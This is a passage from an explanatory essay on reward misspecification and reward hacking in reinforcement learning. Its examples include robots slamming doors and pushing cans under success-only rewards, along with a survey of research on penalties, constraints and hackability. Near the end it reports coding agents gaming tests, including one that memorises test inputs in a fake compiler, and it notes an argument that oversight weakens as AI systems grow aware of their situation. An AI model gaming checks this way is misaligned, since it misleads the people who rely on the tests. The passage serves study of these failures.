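The case against the slam is that it can cause damage, noise or injury, which the success test doesn't measure. In *VidForce*, Mohiuddin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects for drawers and doors. Their system watches a person open or close something and predicts how much force a gripper would need at each moment. They compared forces that vary over time with a constant pull strong enough to get the object moving.

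The table shows six of their simulated runs, in three pairs. The first run in each pair replays the varying force from a smooth demonstration, and the second pulls with that demonstration's peak force throughout. The last column comes from separate runs with a model of a human hand in the gap.

| Object and pull | Energy on hitting the end stop (joules) | Force on the stop (newtons) | Force on a hand (newtons) |
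|---|---|---|---|
| Empty drawer, varying | 0.00 | 0 | 39 |
| Empty drawer, constant | 1.14 | 307 | 272 |
| Drawer with a 35 kg block, varying | 0.00 | 0 | 143 |
| Drawer with a 35 kg block, constant | 1.25 | 1,817 | 501 |
| Oven door, varying | 0.01 | 35 | 71 |
| Oven door, constant | 0.25 | 163 | 139 |

All six runs opened the drawer or door fully, so a yes-or-no test would score them the same. ISO/TS 15066, a safety specification for robots that work near people, allows a moving part to transfer at most 0.49 joules to a hand and to clamp it with at most 140 newtons. The constant pull exceeded both limits on the drawers. It also made loose cans and boxes in a drawer slide 8 centimetres and hit the walls, while the varying force made them slide 1 centimetre without hitting the walls.

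Mohiuddin and colleagues also simulated 48 recorded interactions, 19 of which were closings. A constant force at the predicted peak completed all 48, but it slammed two of the closings with more than 0.49 joules. The predicted varying force slammed none, but completed only 83 per cent of the interactions. A designer who chose by success rate would pick the constant force, despite the slams. The varying force completed 96 per cent when it followed the object's position instead of the clock, so the conflict wasn't inevitable.

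A habit that is safe on a light door can be dangerous on a heavy one. The energy of a moving door is

E = ½ × m × v²

where v is the speed of the handle and m is the door's mass as felt at the handle. For a uniform door with its handle at the free edge, m is a third of the door's mass. Mohiuddin and colleagues use 3 kilograms as a typical mass for a cupboard door and 15 for a refrigerator door. At a handle speed of 0.8 metres per second, the cupboard door carries 0.32 joules, which is within the hand limit, and the refrigerator door carries 1.6, more than three times the limit. In their recordings, people closed cupboard doors at 0.11 to 0.38 metres per second.

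They also tried constant forces on a real Spot robot, which has four legs and an arm. A force of 8 newtons opened a drawer, but 20 newtons didn't open an oven door. At 40 newtons the gripper got stuck, and at 50 the door opened and fell shut again. At 60 newtons the door opened, but the gripper was moving at 91 centimetres per second when a safety limit stopped the run. If the door weighed 9 kilograms, as they assume, it had about 1.5 joules of kinetic energy. With the varying force, the robot opened the door in 8 of 9 runs and finished at an average of 18 centimetres per second.

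None of these robots learned to slam by reinforcement learning, and most of the tests involved opening. The results show that impacts can differ greatly even when something opens or closes fully, but they don't show how hard Hejna and Sadigh's arm hit its door.

A further problem is that Door Close accepts a door that is slightly ajar, so a robot can score 100 per cent without latching it. A slam might engage a spring latch better than a gentle push would, and some old car doors only close when slammed.

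### The can that the robot pushed

Li and colleagues found a similar shortcut in SimpleVLA-RL, first published in September 2025, and welcomed it. One of their simulated tasks was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, moved it and put it down. After reinforcement learning with the success-only reward, the model pushed the can to its target without grasping it. The same thing happened when the task was to place one object to the left or right of another.

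Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut". They describe it as a more efficient solution that the model discovered by itself, and compare it to the "Aha Moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that began to re-examine its own reasoning during reinforcement learning. They explain that grasping and pushing earn the same reward when the task succeeds, so the model can use either.

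Equal rewards explain why pushing was allowed, but not why it took over. This reward has no bonus for speed, so pushing would become more common mainly by succeeding more often. That seems plausible, since a robot that pushes can't drop the can or miss its grip. Li and colleagues had also made the model more likely to try unfamiliar actions by making its choices more random and letting the probability of unlikely actions rise faster.

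In both the pushed can and the slammed door, the success test checks where the object ends up, and the robot uses simple contact instead of a grasp. Hejna and Sadigh didn't object to the slam, just as the people who reported the pushed can didn't object to the push. But the two behaviors differ in consequences that the test doesn't check. A can that slides slowly across a table ends up in as good a condition as one the robot carried, while a slammed door can damage the frame or hinges or injure someone's fingers.

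Whether pushing or slamming is a failure depends on the setting and on what the designer cares about, and neither success test includes these. Pushing would be a failure if the can were open and full, if the table scratched easily, or if a glass stood in the way. A slam would be harmless on a light cupboard door with rubber stops in an empty room. The judgement also depends on the purpose of the work. Li and colleagues wanted to show that reinforcement learning can go beyond its demonstrations, so a departure from them was good news. They observed the pushing only in simulation, and their real-robot tests used other tasks.

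A designer who cares how the robot closes the door has to build that preference into the training, and each way of doing so leaves something unspecified.

### Penalties put a price on bad manners

The force penalty in the Franka door reward is larger for a long, gentle pull than for a short blow. A penalty that applies only above a force limit avoids this. *FORGE* trains robots for assembly tasks with such a penalty, and *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar one.

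Suppose the Door Close reward subtracted 1 point for every newton above 60 at each step. A steady pull of 50 newtons would incur no penalty. A 500-newton blow lasting one step would lose 440 points, slightly more than the 420 points by which the slam beats the careful close without discounting. But a 400-newton blow would lose only 340, so a somewhat softer slam would still win. The robot would still hit the door whenever the reward gained by saving time exceeded the penalty.

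A force penalty need not make the robot worse at its task. In *FORGE* (2024), policies trained with the penalty had higher success rates than those trained without it. The robot also needs to sense the force, since policies without force readings often exceeded the 7.5-newton limit when the controller was stiff.

The force penalty also depends on the controller that carries out the policy's actions. In a simulated door task in *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space* (2021), the average force penalty was 25 with one controller and 149 with another. A speed penalty is easier to calculate because it needs no force sensor, but the same speed is much more dangerous with a heavy door than with a light one.

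### Limits in place of prices

A designer can instead set a limit and leave the weight to the training program:

maximise the average return, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The usual method subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − limit))

λ grows when the robot exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty, and shrinks when the robot stays below it. The designer chooses a physical limit, such as 0.49 joules, instead of deciding how many points to subtract per joule.

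In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an energy penalty with an energy limit on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall. They wanted it to walk stably without wasting energy. They first tried nine different weights for the penalty. Small weights didn't save energy, large ones made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. They then replaced the penalty with a limit of 60 joules per 24-second episode for slow walking. In simulation, the robot met the limit and stayed upright. On the real robot, the limit led to about 2.3 times less energy use than the penalty.

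Huang and colleagues still had to search for a workable energy limit, which took about four hours each time. Training became less stable as they added more limits, so they used only two, one for energy and one for symmetrical movement. The other aims stayed in the reward as weighted terms, including a penalty for foot forces above 50 newtons.

A limit on the average also allows rare, severe violations. If nine closes deliver 0.1 joules each and the tenth delivers 4, the average is 0.49 joules. *MDPO* (2026), on robot hands, therefore distinguishes limits on a running total, which suit excessive joint motion, from limits that must hold in every state, which suit hazardous positions of the fingers and arm.

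*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. The estimate depends on the worst future moment instead of the sum of all moments. Training uses only the task reward when the network predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only the safety estimate otherwise. Compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method that limits the average safety cost, this reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57 per cent across five navigation and manipulation settings and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Some violations remained, and the safety scores came from a model that evaluates images, which might not show how hard a door hits its frame.

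Limits can replace the reward altogether. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) taught a six-legged robot with wheels to stand up using only limits, such as a maximum error in its final pose. Five hand-written rewards had failed to get it upright. The real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

They also added the limits one at a time. With limits only on the final pose and on falling, the fastest leg joint reached 3.0 radians per second. Adding a rule against the body touching the floor reduced contact, but the legs swung at up to 8.9 radians per second until a limit on leg speed brought this down to 1.1. A designer who forbids one kind of bad contact with a door could similarly push the robot towards another fault that no rule covers. In the final version, the body still touched the floor 0.6 per cent of the time, although the rule allowed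 no contact.

A controller can guarantee a limit on its own commands, but not on their physical effects. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) trained a simulated robot to insert pegs at an angle. The controller always kept its gain, which sets how strongly it corrects errors in position, within a permitted range, but the policy had to learn to stay within the force limit, which it received as an input. It inserted the peg without exceeding that limit in 85.8 per cent of attempts, against 50.1 per cent for a controller with a fixed gain. On a door, a controller could limit the strength of the arm's commands in the same way, but the force of the impact would still depend on the door.

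### Staying close to demonstrations

A designer who can't describe good manners can demonstrate them. Training can then subtract a penalty for departing from the policy that learned by imitation:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the reference policy π_ref. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises that difference. Li and colleagues removed this term from the standard version of the algorithm they adapted, partly to save memory and partly because it could discourage new behaviour.

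Suppose that the reference policy pushes the can in 1 per cent of attempts and grasps it in the rest, and that pushing succeeds 90 per cent of the time and grasping 30 per cent. If we treat the choice as a single decision, the best policy multiplies the original odds of pushing by exp(0.6/β). It pushes in 17 per cent of attempts when β is 0.2 and in 80 per cent when β is 0.1. Without the term, it always pushes. By choosing β, the designer again sets a trade-off, this time between success and resemblance to the demonstrations.

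The term would also discourage any departure from the demonstrations, whether it was harmful, like a slam, or an improvement, like a better grip that no demonstrator had used. If the demonstrators slammed the door, the term would encourage the robot to do the same. Even careful demonstrations don't show whether the demonstrator cared about the handle, the speed or only that the door was shut.

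## Would more careful design prevent it?

The slam isn't hard to discourage once the designer knows about it and considers it a fault. The designer can reward door movement only while the robot holds the handle, or limit the force it uses. It is harder to write a reward without loopholes before anyone has seen a robot exploit one. Some practitioners think skill and testing are enough, while others expect that during training the robot will find a loophole the designer missed.

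### How experts write a reward

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent said by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people design reward functions. Most were graduate students at American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research.

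The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry whenever it hasn't just eaten, can eat only if it isn't thirsty, and has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. An agent with a good policy therefore goes back and forth between food and water.

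The reward had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose them, along with a learning algorithm and its settings, and those with the ten best agents won a $10 bonus. A sparse reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards.

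Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward, so failures of training didn't affect the result. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards favoured the right behaviour, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. In the opposite-corners case, 16 of 30 people had written a reward that didn't match the task.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. Each number looks reasonable as a grade for that condition, but the agent adds them up over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent earns up to 2.7 points walking to the food and up to 10 during about ten steps of eating, then gets thirsty and loses 9 on the way back. That makes at most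 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can earn up to 0.3 per step, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever.

Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent graded conditions in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. The Door Close formula has a similar weakness, because an arm can collect points by hovering beside an open door.

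Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm, which they call overfitting. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, a variant of DQN, one discarded reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, compared with 1,031 for the reward that replaced it.

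This test did not take into account the algorithm that each participant had chosen, so the submitted reward may have been the better one for that algorithm. The problem appears when someone reuses the reward with another algorithm, as researchers do with every benchmark. In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learning agent did with them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 reordered the ranking almost completely. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

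The study covered one toy problem and gave people only an hour. The developers of the cabinet-door reward in ManiSkill2 had more than a month, but they had over 20 numbers to set instead of four.

### Published rewards that favour a crash

Research that passed peer review has similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They drew up eight checks. Four look for definite faults:

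- hints about how to drive that may change which policy is best
- a ranking of outcomes that people would reject
- too much tolerance of risk
- loopholes that trained cars exploit

The other four are warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes the formula counts twice, trial-and-error tuning, and incomplete descriptions of the training set-up.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards contained hints about how to drive. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error.

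For nine of the rewards, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. This can happen when the points for driving the first half of the route outweigh the penalty for the collision.

They also calculated how much risk each reward accepts. If p is the chance of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

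G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose arriving earns 10 points, crashing loses 90 and staying parked earns 0. Then p is 0.9, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash per 95 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have accepted about 4,666 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for such a driver.

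A designer might defend a small crash penalty by arguing that a large one can teach the car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Knox and colleagues' results describe the reward formulas, not the cars trained with them. The calculations leave out discounting, which nearly all the projects used in training, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game. The researchers found no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars' behaviour, perhaps because designers who work by trial and error notice those and remove them. Subtler faults remained, such as a car that drove badly because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

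Comparing outcomes would also have exposed the slam. The designer would only need to add up the reward for each of two outcomes, and the slam's total is higher under the Door Close reward. But the designer would first have to think of the slam as a possible outcome.

### Three exploited rewards

Erdem Biyik, who worked in Dorsa Sadigh's lab at Stanford, had a robot arm that was supposed to hold a cylinder in the air. The arm knocked the cylinder upward and made a fist beside it. A reward based on the cylinder's height would favour this, because such a reward doesn't require the fingers to be around the cylinder. A careful designer could have foreseen the problem, since the instruction was to hold the cylinder, not just to raise it.

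In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Their reward gave 0.125 points for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 centimetres above the table and 1 for stacking it. They assumed that the brick could reach that height only if the arm was holding it. But in one version the program used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm earned the 0.25 points by flipping the brick over instead of grasping it. If the point was on the underside, for example, flipping the brick would raise it. The reward should have required the whole brick to leave the table.

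This was a programming error, and a designer could have found it by turning the brick over in the simulator and watching the reward. Popov and colleagues list it among several "unexpected failure cases". In another, the arm didn't stack the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A designer could have predicted that failure by adding up the reward step by step. After these corrections, the final policy stacked the brick in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

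OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the third case, a boat trained to play the racing game *CoastRunners*. The reward was the game's score, which counts targets hit along the route but not progress around the course. It lacked the condition that the boat finish the race. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

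OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. A careful designer could have suspected a loop, because the targets reappeared and Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had ridden in circles 18 years earlier. Predicting that the loop would earn more than finishing would have been harder, because that depended on where the targets were and how quickly they reappeared. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a computer-game car that had to optimise for speed spun in a tight circle.

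In hindsight, an ordinary check could have revealed each of these gaps. But specialists missed them, and each check requires someone to ask the right question about that particular reward.

### Why almost any two rewards disagree somewhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for rewards that would be safe whatever the robot does. They call two reward functions **hackable**, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B such that

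J₁(A) < J₁(B) and J₂(A) > J₂(B)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, the proxy reward prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, even if one of them ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the points for the rooms it cleans.

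| True points (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy points | Policies that the proxy ranks the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

In the second row, cleaning the attic earns 1 proxy point and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns no proxy points and a true reward of 2. In the fourth, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 proxy points and a true reward of 2.5, while cleaning the kitchen earns 1 proxy point and a true reward of 3. So a designer can sometimes leave out a room or ignore differences between rooms, but only if the omission doesn't matter too much.

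The first row is safe only because the robot makes definite choices. Suppose it can also choose at random. Policy A cleans the attic with a probability of 60 per cent and does nothing else. Policy B cleans the attic with a probability of 50 per cent and always cleans the kitchen. On average, the proxy gives A 0.6 points and B 0.5, but the true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5. The proxy favours A for its slightly better chance of a clean attic because it gives no points for the kitchen.

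Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, meaning all policies that may choose their actions at random. They prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over this set only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. In every other case, the proxy ranks some policy above one that is better under the true reward.

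In the proof, a policy's average return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, with later rewards discounted. Small changes to a policy that acts with some randomness can shift these frequencies slightly in almost any direction. Unless the two reward functions rank policies identically, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that earn nearly the maximum proxy reward, or only policies with almost no randomness.

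The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never choose at random. Every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) rederives the main theorem and adds a small missing condition to the finite-set result, which rules out an unusual arrangement of policies. The designer still has to find an unhackable proxy, and the theorem doesn't show that the one already written is likely to be unhackable.

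A hackable reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Training may never reach the policies that the proxy misranks, or the difference between them may be too small to matter. Some reversals are also harmless. For a dishwashing agent, a policy that solved climate change would count as a reversal if it had a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

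The best policy can even be the same under both rewards. Suppose cleaning each of three rooms is truly worth 1 point, but the proxy gives 1, 2 and 4 points, with the 4 for the kitchen. A robot with time for all three rooms cleans them all under either reward. If it has time only for the kitchen or the other two rooms, the kitchen earns more under the proxy (4 points against 3), but the other two earn more under the true reward (2 points against 1). So whether the proxy is good enough depends on what the robot can do and how far its training gets.

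A correct reward can also fail if the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for models of how the environment responds. On large sets of policies, two models that rank policies differently will almost always rank some pair in opposite orders, even with the same reward. Unlike with rewards, a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe alternative. If the simulated hinge cannot be damaged, a slam will incur no penalty in training, even when the designer has correctly penalised hinge damage.

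### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how often faulty rewards cause harm in practice. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

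With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of these cases, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size. In one of the four, a car had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25, and the average speed rises to 22.5, which earns a higher reward even though one car never arrives.

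In most of the simulations, the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, even in agents that exploited the difference between them. A designer who checked only that the two usually rose together would have been falsely reassured. Larger networks did no harm with the other four faulty rewards, although with one of them the true reward fell when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer.

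Newer results, mostly from language models, don't show a simple trend with capability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Every model scored lower on the hidden tests, though the drop was smaller for stronger models. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

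Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, though some of it may come from ordinary mistakes. Other cases were clearly deliberate exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less reward hacking in larger models, and better reward design reduced it further, but even the best combination had a rate of 11.9 per cent. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gave better answers but exploited a weak grader at about the same rate as smaller ones. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training on the proxy widened the gap between proxy and hidden rewards at every model size tested. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking on coding tasks appeared only above a certain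 model size, much like the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw.

The results may be mixed partly because the agents had different information about the task. The networks in Pan and colleagues' tests learned only from the faulty formula, so a more capable network could only get better at maximising it. The coding agents could read a specification, and a stronger model may infer its author's intent more accurately. An arm trained from scratch on the Door Close reward likewise has only a formula to learn from. A vision-language-action model has an instruction and demonstrations, but these may not be enough. Li and colleagues' robot learned to push the can even though it had seen only demonstrations of grasping.

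In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect on a simulated robot arm. They left the policy unchanged but had it propose up to 75 short movements at a time, and a program chose the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers added errors to these predictions. The table shows results for 60 tasks, in per cent, averaged over the three kinds of error.

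| Choice of movement | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 43.8 | 10.3 |
| Best of 75, faulty predictions | 47.0 | 9.1 |
| Best of 75, correct predictions | 49.8 | 4.5 |

On average, choosing with a faulty score was slightly better than not choosing at all. But in some tasks, having more proposals to choose from made the robot much less successful. When it had to hand over a can of soda and the predicted positions were off by about 10 centimetres, its success rate fell from 50 per cent with 5 proposals to 10 per cent with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because it showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts.

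They also tried discarding every movement that the program predicted to be unsafe. With position errors, the number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with 5 proposed movements to 161 with 75. The more movements the program could choose from, the more often it found one that was unsafe but looked safe. Picking at random among the high-scoring movements, instead of always taking the top one, reduced the harm in some settings.

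### What testing can catch

Practitioners can reply that nobody uses the first version of a reward. They train a robot, watch videos of it, correct the reward and train again, then test the robot in situations it wasn't trained on. Popov and colleagues corrected a series of faults this way. Zhang and colleagues did the same when they capped their door-opening robot's reward for walking. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that reward hacking has so far usually been avoidable in practice.

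Better tools can help too. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours. Without ties, the measure is

agreement = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Suppose a person prefers a careful close to a slam and a slam to an open door. The Door Close reward ranks the slam first, the careful close second and the open door last. Its ranking matches the person's on two of the three pairs and differs on one. Subtracting the one mismatch from the two matches and dividing by three gives an agreement score of 0.33, where 1 is full agreement. The designer can calculate this without training a robot. In a test on the Hungry Thirsty task, 11 practitioners chose rewards that led to good policies 41 per cent more often when they used this measure.

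*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method that learns a correction to a faulty reward from comparisons of behaviour, in simulations like those of Pan and colleagues.

All of these methods depend on someone seeing the fault and recognising it. Booth and colleagues' participants also revised their rewards, trying about four each, but many ended up with one that worked only when food and water were close together. Meta-World's designers tested their revisions by success rate, which would not have exposed a slam. The benchmark in the thrown-package case counted the throw as a success.

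Some faults are also too rare to show up in short tests. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot could raise its reward by holding its position in a small region. Random movements almost never revealed this, but once a target happened to lie inside the region, a standard algorithm consistently learned to exploit it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final version for longer than the versions they used to tune the reward, which gives such faults more time to appear.

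Finding a rare fault takes many tests. If a finished policy slams the door in 1 of 1,000 episodes, someone who watches 100 videos has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one slam. That is easy in a simulator, where a program can record the peak force in every episode if somebody has decided to measure it. Zhang and colleagues ran 40 trials on their door with a real robot. Even if that many trials produced no slams, the true slam rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

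Automated detectors can catch unexpected behaviour, but not reliably. Pan and colleagues tried to identify harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector in their main comparison did well on some tasks but scored below 60 per cent on at least one (chance is 50 per cent). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that careful scrutiny will become less effective as AI systems become aware of their own situation, though this concern hardly applies to a small network that only closes doors.

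The practitioners' reply is strongest for one robot with a narrow job. A team that cares about slams can compare a slam with a careful close on paper, record the force in thousands of simulated episodes and try the result on a real door. These checks would probably catch the fault in the Door Close reward. They would be much less reliable for a robot that has to handle every door in a house, because each new door or person nearby adds situations where the reward might be wrong. Inverse reward design is meant for such situations, but it still depends on features that distinguish them.

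Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before use. This also makes sense for a hand-written reward. Training favors whatever behavior earns more points, but a finished policy no longer changes, so a team can test it without proving that its reward has no gaps. The results hold for doors like those tested, and the team has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the robot.
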